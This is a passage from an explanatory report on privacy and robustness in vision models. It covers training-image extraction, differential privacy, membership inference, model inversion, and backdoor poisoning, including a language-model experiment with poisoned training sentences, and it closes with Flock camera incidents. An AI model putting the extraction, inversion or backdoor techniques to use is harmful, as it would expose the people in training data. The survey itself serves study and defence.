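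Nasr and colleagues found that Google's Imagen, a larger model than Stable Diffusion, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images they tried. It also reproduced three of the 500 most unusual images, which each appeared only once in its training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 unusual images tried in the same test. Removing duplicates before training should therefore help, but it may not protect people whose images appear only once.

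Later work has extracted training images without knowing any captions. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, partly covered a picture with noise, had Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove the noise, and repeated this thousands of times. The picture drifted until it settled on an image that kept coming back. Many of these final images were memorised training images, including stock photographs, watermarks and a room scene that online shops use to display artwork. The attacker needs control over the noise as well as the prompt, so this works on a downloaded model but not through an ordinary website.

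Results for a later version suggest less copying of individual images. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 2 on 164 images that earlier work suggested it had memorised, mostly product photographs from a flooring company. Its statistical test did not confirm that the model had copied any of them, but it did detect memorisation in 27 of the 56 families of similar photographs. The model seems to have learned the common layout of these pictures rather than any one of them. This matters less for privacy with photographs of flooring than it would with photographs of people.

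The piece-by-piece generators copied more training images. Kowalczuk and colleagues picked 5,000 that seemed likely to have been memorised, gave the largest model the beginning of each, and had it complete the rest. It reproduced 698 almost exactly, while the largest models of two other designs reproduced 36 and five. The model had therefore memorised those images, but someone without the training set couldn't recover them this way, because the researchers used that set to choose the images and supply their beginnings.

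Developers can also try to stop a generator from reproducing images it has memorised. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) changes how a model generates a picture, to steer it away from the memorised image. The image may still be stored in the model's weights, so someone who downloads the model could run it without the protection.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, give the standard definition. Let X and X′ be two training sets that differ in one record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

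Pr[M(X) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) is in S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection. This ε is unrelated to the perturbation budget, which uses the same letter. The term δ allows for a small failure of the guarantee, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of training records.

The most common method of private training changes how the model learns from each batch of images:

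1. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each image, to find out how that image would change the model's weights.
2. Clip each gradient, which means shortening it to a maximum length C if it is longer.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise with standard deviation σC to the total for every weight.
4. Divide by the number of images in the batch, B, and use the result to update the model.

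In symbols, the update uses

g = (1/B) · [ Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + noise ].

Clipping limits how much one image can change the model, and the noise hides whether it did. Software adds up the privacy loss from all the updates to calculate the final ε.

With C and σ both equal to 1, 1,000 images whose gradients all point in the same direction can move the total by 1,000, while any one of them can move it by only 1. The model can therefore learn what the images have in common without revealing much about any one of them. But training adds noise to the update for every weight. In a network with 10 million weights, the noise vector has a length of about 3,200, more than three times the largest total the batch can produce, so private training usually reduces accuracy.

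The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be the set of models that make the attacker say "member". The probability of S is the true-positive rate if the image was in the training set and the false-positive rate if it wasn't, so

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the true-positive rate can be at most about 0.27 per cent (2.718 × 0.1) plus δ. This bound holds for any attacker, even one who has the model's weights and every other training image. It also limits extraction, because someone who could reliably recover an image from the model could tell that it had been in the training set.

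At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the formula gives a limit of 298 per cent, which rules nothing out because the rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Applying the definition to the attacker's "not a member" answers gives a slightly tighter limit of 99.97 per cent. The table shows the limit, ignoring δ, at several values of ε, next to the results of a model that Mokhtari and colleagues trained to grade eye disease in EyePACS. The score measures how well a model ranks images by disease, with 50 for guesswork and 100 for a perfect ranking.

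| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate | EyePACS score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 69.3 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 79.2 |
| 5 | 14.8% | 79.8 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 80.8 |
| No private training | 100% | 83.6 |

A weak limit doesn't mean that attacks will succeed, because it covers the worst possible attacker and the most exposed image. Real attacks may be far less effective. There is a similar gap between certified and measured robustness.

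The privacy guarantee normally covers one image rather than one person. The CheXpert dataset contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 each. For a patient with three images, training at ε = 1 gives only the protection that ε = 3 would give a single image, so the limit rises from 0.27 per cent to about 2 per cent.

### What private training costs

Accuracy falls most when a model learns everything from private images. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) cites 56.4 per cent as the best such result on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, while ordinary networks achieve about 95 per cent. Its own method reaches 82.96 per cent, but with a weaker guarantee that protects the images and not their labels, which in a medical dataset may be diagnoses.

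*DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) reports 38.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8, close to the best result it cites, 39.2 per cent. A model trained without differential privacy gets about 80 per cent. At ε = 8, the formal guarantee barely limits membership inference, so the operator loses about half the accuracy in exchange for very little guaranteed protection.

Starting from a model already trained on public images reduces the accuracy lost to private training. Hudişteanu and colleagues adapted one to CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and got 97.14 per cent accuracy, against 98.53 without privacy. Mokhtari and colleagues reached 94.7 per cent at ε = 1. But CIFAR-10 contains everyday objects, much like the public images, so these results may not hold for images that differ more from the public ones.

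Medical images look very different, and the loss is greater. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), models pretrained on ImageNet lost 13 to 29 points on five chest X-ray datasets when ε was at most 1. On CheXpert, the score fell from 81.8 to 67.2. Mokhtari and colleagues got 78.2 on CheXpert at ε = 1 without any public images, using fixed, hand-designed filters for the first stage of the model. The loss therefore depends heavily on the method, and one study isn't enough for an operator to judge it.

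Public images raise their own privacy problem because the guarantee doesn't cover the people in them. Mokhtari and colleagues treat LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, as public for some of their tests, but Nasr and colleagues point out that it contains accidentally released medical images of several patients.

### A realistic threat or an auditing tool?

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that earlier tests overstated the danger. Many of the models in those tests were far more confident about their training images than about new ones, which is exactly what LiRA exploits. Developers have reasons to avoid this anyway, since it often means that a model will do worse in use. (Adversarial training can also affect leakage, as the next section explains.)

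The researchers repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Against a model trained as in the 2021 study, the true-positive rate was 10.27 per cent. Standard methods for reducing overconfidence, such as more varied alterations of the training images, lowered it to 2.72 per cent. Starting from a model already trained on ImageNet lowered it further, to 0.52 per cent, and raised accuracy from 93.6 to 97.0 per cent. On a set of traffic-sign images, the rate was 0.11 per cent, about the same as guessing.

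These models had no formal privacy guarantee, yet the measured rate on CIFAR-10, 0.52 per cent, was only about twice the limit that differential privacy guarantees at ε = 1. But that rate is an average for one attack, while the guarantee covers every image and every attack. The rate also applies only to images from the second stage of training; Jebreel and Sánchez did not measure how much the model revealed about ImageNet.

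They also question how much an attacker can learn from a positive result. Earlier studies usually assumed that half of the candidate images were members, and set the threshold using the target model's own training data, which an outsider wouldn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez set it from the shadow models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent. If one candidate in a hundred was a member, about 95 per cent of positive results were correct for the overconfident model, 67 per cent for the better-trained one and 49 per cent for the one that started from ImageNet. A wrongly identified patient could still suffer if an insurer believed the result, but a company accused on the basis of such a result could plausibly deny the accusation.

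The flagged images also changed from one training run to the next. Across 12 runs that differed only in their random choices, the attack flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 every time. The overall ranking of images from most to least exposed was much more stable. Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that LiRA is more reliable for ranking images in an audit than for picking out individual members. This instability makes it harder for an auditor to identify which patients need extra protection. It offers little reassurance to a patient whom the released model exposes, because the attack only has to work on that model.

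Carlini and colleagues instead consider an attack successful if it reliably identifies even a few people in a sensitive data set, however badly it does on the rest. Both sides require positive results to be trustworthy. They disagree mainly about how often attacks produce such results on models that companies would really use.

The answer depends on the model, but for a well-trained classifier the evidence favours Jebreel and Sánchez. An outsider needs the image, its label, similar data and hundreds of shadow models, and may still get an answer that is wrong half the time. The operator, who already has the data, can run the attack before release. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of data leakage, which makes it a useful first check. It can reveal a problem but can't prove that the model is safe.

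Large image generators provide stronger evidence that the threat is real. The 94.57 per cent result came from a model that anyone could download, and the attack did not need shadow models. Even so, if only one candidate in a hundred were a member, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would make about half of the positive results wrong. Extraction doesn't have this problem, because a near-copy of a private photograph does harm without any further inference. For most operators of face-recognition systems, stolen face templates are a more immediate danger, and encryption and access control protect against it better than any change to the training.

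### People filmed after training

All the attacks on training data assume that the person at risk appears in the training set, but most people filmed by cameras never do. Suppose a city trains a face-recognition model at ε = 1 on photographs of volunteers, then connects it to its street cameras. The volunteers have a strong guarantee that the model reveals little about whether their pictures were used. A passer-by has no guarantee, because their face was never in the training set. The model can still recognise them, and the city can record where they went.

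The same is true of an employee who registers at a face-recognition door after the supplier has trained the model. Training with differential privacy protects neither the employee's stored template nor the entry log. If the supplier later retrains the model on footage from the door, a new privacy guarantee could cover the employee's images in that training set, but not the stored footage.

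## Does strengthening one of the three weaken another?

An operator who wants a vision model to resist altered images and reveal little about its training images could combine adversarial training with differential privacy. But both methods change how the model learns, so each can affect the protection the other provides. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) calls such side effects unintended interactions. Some are mathematically unavoidable, but others come from a particular way of training, and a better method could remove them.

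### Adversarial training and membership inference

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) compared ordinary and robust models on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and Yale Face (38 people under varied lighting). They tested six robust training methods, then ran membership inference on equal numbers of training images and new ones, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows their results for ordinary training and adversarial training with PGD.

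| Test set | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, new images | Correct membership guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.01% | 0% | 0% | 57.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 87.25% | 96.08% | 46.61% | 75.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 92.18% | 4.35% | 4.14% | 57.12% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 90.88% | 96.91% | 68.06% | 64.49% |
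| Yale Face | Ordinary | 98.25% | 4.53% | 2.92% | 55.85% |
| Yale Face | Adversarial | 96.69% | 99.00% | 77.63% | 68.83% |

Their explanation is that adversarial training makes the model fit a whole neighbourhood around each training image rather than just the image itself, so each image influences the model more. To check this, they removed some CIFAR-10 images from the training set and retrained both models. The robust model's confidence on the removed images changed more than the ordinary model's did.

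The robustness also carries over poorly to new images, so an attacker can alter an image with PGD and guess "member" if the model still classifies it correctly. On CIFAR-10 this simple test would be right for 96.08 per cent of members and 53.39 per cent of non-members, or 74.7 per cent on average, which is within a percentage point of the best result in the table. The test is useless against the ordinary model, because PGD fools that model on every image.

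Larger perturbation budgets in training made the leak worse. The same attack on CIFAR-10 models was right 66.54 per cent of the time with a budget of 2/255 and 72.43 per cent with 4/255. Training for certified robustness gave mixed results. One such method raised the attack's accuracy on Yale Face to 76.05 per cent, but on Fashion-MNIST, models trained with any of the three certified methods leaked less than ordinarily trained ones. Those certified models fitted their training images poorly, and their clean accuracy was only 74 to 86 per cent.

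Song and colleagues reduced the leak by penalising differences between the model's responses to altered and unaltered images. On Fashion-MNIST this lowered the attack's accuracy from 64.49 to 51.49 per cent, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on unaltered images by about four points. On Yale Face the attack's accuracy fell only to 63.14 per cent, still well above the figure for the ordinary model. More training data should also reduce the leak, according to a proof by Hayes and co-workers that Duddu and colleagues cite.

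These are average accuracies, which are a poor guide to how many people an attacker could identify with confidence. The models were also heavily fitted to their training images, and better training greatly reduces leakage from ordinary classifiers. Song and colleagues leave open whether the conflict is fundamental. Robustness does not necessarily bring membership leakage, since a hand-written classifier would have no training images to reveal, however robust it was. The conflict arises when a model has to learn robustness from a limited number of images.

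### Are robust models easier to invert?

Model inversion searches for an image that a model strongly associates with a label, such as "horse". On an ordinary model, the search usually ends in a meaningless pattern, because many such patterns are classified as "horse" with high confidence. Adversarial training makes the model less responsive to these patterns, so the search has to produce an image that looks more like a horse. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this on CIFAR-10 with three inversion attacks in *Robust or Private?*. *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023) adds that the privacy leakage may grow with the perturbation budget used in training.

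Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, tested the link between robustness and privacy in face classifiers by reversing adversarial training. They slightly altered a picture of one person so that the model misidentified it as someone else, then trained the model to give the wrong name. This made it rely more on faint patterns that people can't see. An attacker then tried to reconstruct the training faces using the model's weights and an image generator that kept the results face-like. A separate classifier recognised the intended person in 84 per cent of reconstructions from ordinary models, but in only 6.5 per cent from the reverse-trained ones. The reverse-trained models kept nearly all their accuracy on unaltered images, but tiny changes to an image could fool them.

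Memorisation doesn't seem to explain these leaks. When Torp and colleagues gave the training images random labels, which a model could learn only by memorising them, inversion failed. When they deleted 97.8 per cent of the pixels in each image before training, the separate classifier still recognised 59.2 per cent of the reconstructions, compared with 63.4 per cent for a model of similar accuracy trained on whole images. The attack recovers what makes a person recognisable rather than a stored photograph. Adding training data reduces membership leakage but may therefore do little to prevent inversion.

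Torp and colleagues also found that robust accuracy almost perfectly predicted how much information leaked from models with three existing inversion defences. But the largest perturbation budget in the regression was 0.0025, less than two-thirds of one brightness level. Every one of these models had zero robust accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255, so the regression compared only fragile models.

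*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026), from the same research group, then included adversarially trained models. The result depended on which classifier judged the reconstructions. An ordinary classifier recognised 82.3 per cent of the faces reconstructed from the undefended model and 43.0 per cent of those from the most strongly adversarially trained one. An adversarially trained classifier recognised 46.3 and 90.1 per cent of the same reconstructions, respectively. Measured by the distance between face templates, the strongest attacks came closest to the real faces when they targeted the undefended model. It is therefore uncertain whether adversarial training makes a face classifier leak more than ordinary training does. Human judges could help settle the question.

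Smith and colleagues have stronger evidence against existing inversion defences. When they changed the standard attack's loss function and increased its step size tenfold, its success rate against one defence rose from 10.5 to 69.2 per cent. The defence had made the original attack fail without removing the information needed for inversion, much as gradient masking does in robustness tests. They don't know whether a practical defence can prevent inversion without making the model less robust.

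### Private training and robust accuracy

Private training, which clips gradients and adds noise, can make a model easier to fool. Duddu and colleagues cite evidence that it leaves training images closer to the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to another, so a smaller change can push them across. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) illustrates the changed boundaries in classifiers of handwritten digits. A theoretical analysis, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), concludes that the noise can worsen robustness, but it covers much simpler networks than those in use. Private training can also mask gradients, so that tests with PGD miss the weakness.

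*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) reported a more favourable result on CIFAR-10. With a model pretrained on public images and then trained privately at ε = 2, robust accuracy was 69 per cent at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, 16 percentage points higher than without private training. At an L2 budget of 0.5, it was 72 per cent, nine points higher. Clean accuracy was 90 per cent. The result depended on the training settings, the public images and the private training method.

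The comparison was with ordinary training, not adversarial training. The non-private model's 53 per cent at 4/255 is surprisingly high for a model never trained on adversarial examples, so the gain needs to be confirmed with the strongest available attacks. Still, the result shows that private training doesn't always lower measured robustness.

Differential privacy can be combined with adversarial training. Engineers can alter each image with PGD, compute its gradient, and then clip the gradient and add noise as usual. The altered image depends only on the original and the model's current weights, so the privacy guarantee is unchanged. However, both methods tend to reduce accuracy. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) is one attempt to guarantee both privacy and robustness in a single model.

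### A robustness certificate from privacy mathematics

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) uses the inequality that defines differential privacy to limit how much a small change to a picture can alter its classification. Its method, PixelDP, adds a layer of random noise to the network, runs the network many times and averages each label's score.

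Suppose the scores lie between 0 and 1, and the noise is strong enough to make them (ε, δ)-differentially private for every change within the perturbation budget. For any label, the average scores s(x) and s(x′) of the original and altered pictures then satisfy

s(x) ≤ e^ε · s(x′) + δ,

and the same holds with x and x′ swapped. Ignoring δ, an attacker can at most divide the leading label's score by e^ε and multiply the runner-up's by e^ε. The leading label is therefore certain to stay ahead if

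s_top > e^(2ε) · s_next + (1 + e^ε)δ.

With a negligible δ, the top score must be more than 2.72 times the next at ε = 0.5, and more than 7.39 times at ε = 1. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4, meet the first requirement but not the second. More noise lowers ε for the same budget but makes the picture harder to classify. Randomised smoothing (described above) later produced tighter certificates from the same kind of noise.

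This certificate protects the classification, not the privacy of the people in the training images. Lecuyer and colleagues state that their training procedure doesn't make the training data differentially private. Song and colleagues tested the method and found that it made membership inference more accurate. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise robustness "based on differential privacy" for a model that reveals more about its training images than an ordinary model does.

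### Backdoors and stolen models

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarizes several experiments in which models trained to resist adversarial examples became easier to backdoor. A plausible reason is that adversarial training makes a model rely less on faint patterns and more on strong, stable ones, and many triggers are strong and stable. An attack limited to 8/255 can't erase a trigger like the white square described earlier, so adversarial training doesn't train the model to ignore it.

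*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports the opposite. With 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked every time on an ordinary model and never on an adversarially trained one. The poisoning raised the adversarially trained model's training error from 2 to 7 per cent, about what one would expect if it had learned everything except the poisoned examples. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) lists several defences that use adversarial training against backdoors.

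The size of the trigger could explain the disagreement. If a trigger fits within the perturbation budget, adversarial training can add it to clean images and require the model to keep giving them their correct labels. Those labels contradict the poisoned examples, so the model can't fit both. A trigger that exceeds the budget creates no such contradiction, so adversarial training might stop a trigger that is a faint pattern but not one that is a pair of sunglasses. Attackers can also adapt their poison. Duddu and colleagues describe work by Wen and co-workers, who poisoned the stable features that robust models rely on.

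Private training limits each example's influence, so it might also weaken backdoors. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller tested this in *Amulet* (2025), but on a language model rather than a vision model. When 67 of the 67,349 training sentences were poisoned, the trigger worked 98.9 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 2.0 per cent after private training at ε = 1. When 3,367 were poisoned, it worked 98.6 per cent of the time even after private training.

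The privacy guarantee is unavoidably weaker for a group of records, such as several X-rays of one patient. For 67 records at ε = 1, the factor e^ε becomes e^67, which is too large to guarantee anything. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain the protection against 67 poisoned sentences, which was observed in an experiment and may not hold for cameras.

Waheed and colleagues also found signs that adversarial training makes a model easier to copy. On CIFAR-10, when the original model was trained with a budget of 0.1, the copy gave the same answer as the original on about 87 per cent of images, roughly eight points more than with a budget of 0.03. But that original classified only about 62 per cent of unaltered images correctly, so the copy would also have reproduced many of its mistakes.

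### Query logs and models on phones

The detector described earlier, which recognises repeated near-copies of an image, has to keep some information about previous images to compare new ones with them, so a conflict between security and privacy is unavoidable. For a face check, the log may show who tried to pass and when, and most of the people in it will be honest users.

The operator can still choose how much to keep. Numerical fingerprints reveal less than photographs, though someone with a photograph and the fingerprinting software might be able to check whether it is in the log. Deleting entries early also reduces what the log can reveal. Suppose the log covers all accounts for seven days and the detector catches every near-copy. An attacker then has to wait more than a week between similar images. Square Attack needed 72 queries on average against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10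 model in the earlier test, so an average search would take at least 71 weeks. Keeping entries for a year would stretch this to 71 years, but few attackers would wait even 71 weeks, so the operator would hold about 52 times as much data for little extra security.

Running the model on the user's phone avoids the upload and the log, but it also gives attackers direct access to the model. The operator can no longer count attempts, and someone who controls the phone might replace the model's answer with "match". Encryption and device attestation make these attacks harder, but the operator still can't see what the user is doing.

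Several of these conflicts can also arise together in a phone app. Attackers can study the app at home, which is one of the cases where Raff and colleagues recommend a robust model. But a robust model may reveal more under the inversion attacks described above. Those attacks require the model's weights, which an attacker may be able to extract from the phone. The app would then expose people in the training set while keeping its user's photograph private. A supplier could reduce that harm by training on synthetic faces.

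### Can engineers predict these interactions?

Duddu and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of defence and eight risks, looking for a common cause of the interactions between them. They proposed that most of these interactions come from overfitting, where a model does better on its training data than on new data, and from memorising individual examples. They list factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, such as the model's size and the amount of training data. For each factor, they record whether it rises or falls as a defence becomes more effective and as a risk grows. If it moves in the same direction in both cases, they take this as a sign that the defence increases the risk.

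Adversarial training and membership inference have six factors in common. Four are reasons to expect the defence to lower the risk and two are reasons to expect it to raise it, so a simple vote would wrongly conclude that the defence lowers the risk. For example, adversarial training moves most training images away from the decision boundary, which should make them harder to identify as members. The framework gives the right answer only if an expert treats the difference between the model's behaviour on training images and on new ones as the decisive factor. This is reasonable because membership inference exploits that difference, but it makes the framework better at organising known results than at predicting new ones. Duddu and colleagues did confirm two predictions by experiment, though on census records rather than images. The inversion results with random labels and deleted pixels are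 also hard to explain by memorisation.

*Amulet* is a software library that lets engineers measure how a defence against one kind of attack affects a model's exposure to others. Waheed and colleagues used it to test whether adversarial training helps an attacker infer the race or sex of people in face photographs. The attacker's accuracy for race rose from 66.8 to 72.4 per cent at one perturbation budget but was back to 67.8 per cent at a larger one, and accuracy for sex hardly changed. The test was inconclusive because the race results varied by several points between runs and the models were not very robust. Operators who combine defences would do better to test the finished model against each relevant attack than to rely on a general rule.

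## What if the person on camera is the one fooling the system?

In most of the attacks described so far, someone deceives a camera to steal, defraud or cause harm. A driver who covers a car with a pattern so that police cameras won't log it uses similar techniques but may only want privacy. The operator sees this driver as an attacker, though the driver may think the same of the operator.

These views conflict in the case of Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose cameras track vehicles for police departments across the United States. Within a year, a security professional claimed to have hidden a car from its software, outsiders watched its video streams and copied one of its cameras, and police officers faced charges of using its records to follow former partners.

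### Three threat models for one network

A Flock plate reader photographs passing vehicles and sends the pictures to the company's servers. Software there reads the number plates and records details such as make, colour and bumper stickers. The police department that runs the camera can search these records, and departments elsewhere often can too. More than 2,000 agencies had access to records from Alpharetta, a suburb of Atlanta, according to *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026).

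Flock also sells Condor cameras, which can turn and zoom to follow people. Officers can search some footage by typing a description of a person. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that these descriptions sometimes mentioned race or signs of political affiliation.

Flock's network had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities in August 2026 and made more than 20 billion plate scans a month, according to Engadget's *Flock cuts over a quarter of its workforce*. That is about 5,500 scans per camera per day. The table gives a threat model of this network for each of the three goals.

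| | Robustness | Security | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | The software detects vehicles even when someone has altered their appearance | Outsiders can't watch, change or disable the system | Nobody uses the records to learn things about people that they have no good reason to know |
| Protected party | Operator | Operator and people filmed | People filmed |
| Attacker | Driver who wants to avoid detection | Outsider who wants footage or software | Authorised user, or the operator itself |
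| What the attacker knows | Public detectors, perhaps the camera's own software | The camera's location or internet address | The target's number plate or appearance |
| What the attacker can do | Change how the car looks | Open a web page, or take the camera down | Log in and search |
| Measure | Share of altered vehicles detected | Risk level; number of people exposed | Who can search, how long records last, how many searches are improper |

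### A car in a patterned wrap

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City, runs noRecognition, a project that designs patterns to confuse surveillance software. On August 7, 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, he presented a test in which a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in one of his patterns drove past a Flock camera. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We proved it was effective." He also said his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he had tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon body cameras and Clearview AI.

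Different patterns could have defeated different detectors among the 11. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that beating a single model was "a solved problem" for him, and that he was still looking for one pattern that worked on many models at once. A driver needs a pattern nearly that general, because they may pass several makes of camera running different software on one trip. The stickers tested earlier on production cars also worked much better on public detectors than on the unfamiliar software inside the cars.

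Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* gave a more detailed account in September. The camera's software detected the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90 per cent confidence. According to Swearingen, it saves a photograph only when confidence is at least 75 per cent. When the pattern covered only the bodywork, the camera still detected the car, and at times the wrap seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too, which blocked the driver's view. Carscoops does not report the number of passes, so the test shows that the wrap can work on one car and one camera, but not how often it works.

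As with road signs, hiding is hard partly because the camera takes many images. A Flock camera that hackers later copied had produced about 32 images per vehicle. If the software checked them all and the results were independent, a pattern that fooled it on 90 per cent of images would hide the car on only about 3 per cent of passes. The driver would then have to succeed again at the next camera.

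TechSpot explains that a wrapped car still appears in the footage, although the software may not flag it. If Swearingen is right about the threshold, a plate reader that never triggers may save no photograph, but an ordinary video camera nearby will still film the car. The bright pattern makes the Yaris easier for people to remember, and a police officer who watches the video will easily recognise it.

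In 2019, engineers at KU Leuven in Belgium made a printed patch that hid its wearer from a person detector, Futurism reported. The designer Kate Rose instead made clothes with pictures of number plates on them, described in Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion*. Plate readers record the fake plates as real ones. Like a fake road sign, a fake plate has to fool the system just once, but it only adds false records to the database and doesn't hide the wearer's own car.

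### Open video streams and a copied camera

In December 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras were streaming to the open internet. Benn Jordan, a YouTuber and technologist, and the security researcher Jon Gaines had found many of them with Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. Anyone with a camera's address could watch live, download 30 days of video and change settings without a password. A reporter stood at a junction in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself on his phone. Other cameras showed children on a playground. One followed a man on rollerblades along a path in Georgia, and a second exposed camera picked him up minutes later.

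In its reply, *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025), Flock Safety called this a limited problem with a troubleshooting interface on a very small number of devices, and said it had corrected the problem. The company said that no plate readers were affected, that the interface didn't allow control of the cameras, and that the video showed only what people could see from a public road.

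The argument about the public road is weak because a passer-by sees a playground for a minute, while someone with a month of video can work out when a particular child is there without an adult. Accounts also differ on what outsiders could do. WPTV, a Florida television station, reported that they could delete video. If so, the exposure threatened the integrity of police evidence as well as the confidentiality of the footage.

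The person-tracking software was working properly, so a robust detector would have made no difference. The OECD's incident monitor still lists the case, *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches*, under both "Privacy & data governance" and "Robustness & digital security". The entry's summary is AI-generated, but the second label shows how easily a reader could mistake a missing password for a weakness in the vision model.

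The next incident required physical access to a camera. In September 2026 Cox reported that a group calling itself stegan0gram had taken down a Flock camera and copied nearly all of its storage. Flock had said that encryption protected data on its devices, but the hackers found a key stored on the camera that unlocked videos of thousands of vehicle detections. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted. The software detected people as well as vehicles, though the investigation found no evidence of face recognition, according to TechRadar's *Hackers find huge security flaw in Flock's surveillance cameras*.

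According to Digital Trends, the camera's logs covered about three weeks, during which it photographed roughly 50,200 vehicles and generated close to 1.6 million images. TechRadar says the hackers extracted all 1.6 million. Cox gives the number of images only as a count from the logs and describes the unlocked material as video. Either way, a single roadside camera held records of thousands of journeys by people who had no dealings with Flock.

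Flock replied that removing the camera was illegal, that it took security seriously, and that nobody had reported the flaw through its official channel, according to The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026). The first point is true but doesn't help much, because a threat model for a device on a public pole has to include people willing to break the law. Flock could make theft less useful by keeping the key in a chip that won't release it and deleting pictures from the camera as soon as they reach the server.

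The theft also affects robustness. WIRED, which investigated the files jointly with Cox's outlet, ran the recovered detection models on its own test footage. Anyone else with the files who is designing a wrap could likewise test it at home against Flock's real detector instead of relying on public substitutes. Swearingen's test came before the hackers' files were publicised. The plate reader runs on Flock's servers and remains inaccessible, but a driver who defeats the detector in the camera may not need to fool it.

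### Searches by people with passwords

Like the manager who reads the door log in the first section, a police officer who looks up a former partner's car doesn't have to fool the detector or break into anything, and an accurate detector even helps the officer.

In August 2026, police in Shively, Kentucky, arrested one of their own officers. They say he searched 2,048 times between January and May for two vehicles registered to his child's mother. KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* reports that 241 of those searches, about 12 a day, took place while she had a protection order against him. He had given a drug investigation as the reason. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an officer who allegedly searched for his partner's plate 124 times and her former partner's 55 times, entering only "investigation", according to Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee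 Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner* (2026). A North Carolina officer was also arrested in August 2026 for allegedly searching for her boyfriend's ex-wife (ABC News' *Officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras to track boyfriend's ex-wife* (2026)).

An internal inquiry upheld similar allegations against a police officer in Stow, Massachusetts. A woman who had left him, moved and changed her identity found that his department had searched for her license plate several times. The inquiry found that the officer had given false reasons for the searches, and the town cancelled its contract with Flock, according to Jalopnik's *Woman Changed Her Identity To Escape Abusive Cop Ex-Boyfriend*.

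By late August, the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing Flock, had counted at least 47 officers disciplined over alleged stalking of this kind. Nobody knows the true number, because the count includes only cases that someone noticed. In an Atlanta audit of 115,578 police searches made since the start of 2026, reviewers flagged about 79, or 0.07 per cent, for further checks, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What to know about Flock Safety* (2026). The city hasn't established how many of these broke the rules.

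That percentage is a poor measure of harm to individuals. The Milwaukee officer's 179 alleged searches would make up only 0.15 per cent of Atlanta's total, yet they concerned two people's movements over months. An audit for unusual activity will also find 2,048 searches more easily than one, but a single search can be enough to show an abusive former partner which town someone has moved to.

Some searches harm people even when the officer has no personal motive. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* found that local police were searching the network on behalf of the federal immigration agency. Cox adds that police did this even in places that had banned such cooperation, and that a Texas officer searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. A town that installed a camera to find stolen cars may never have agreed to these uses.

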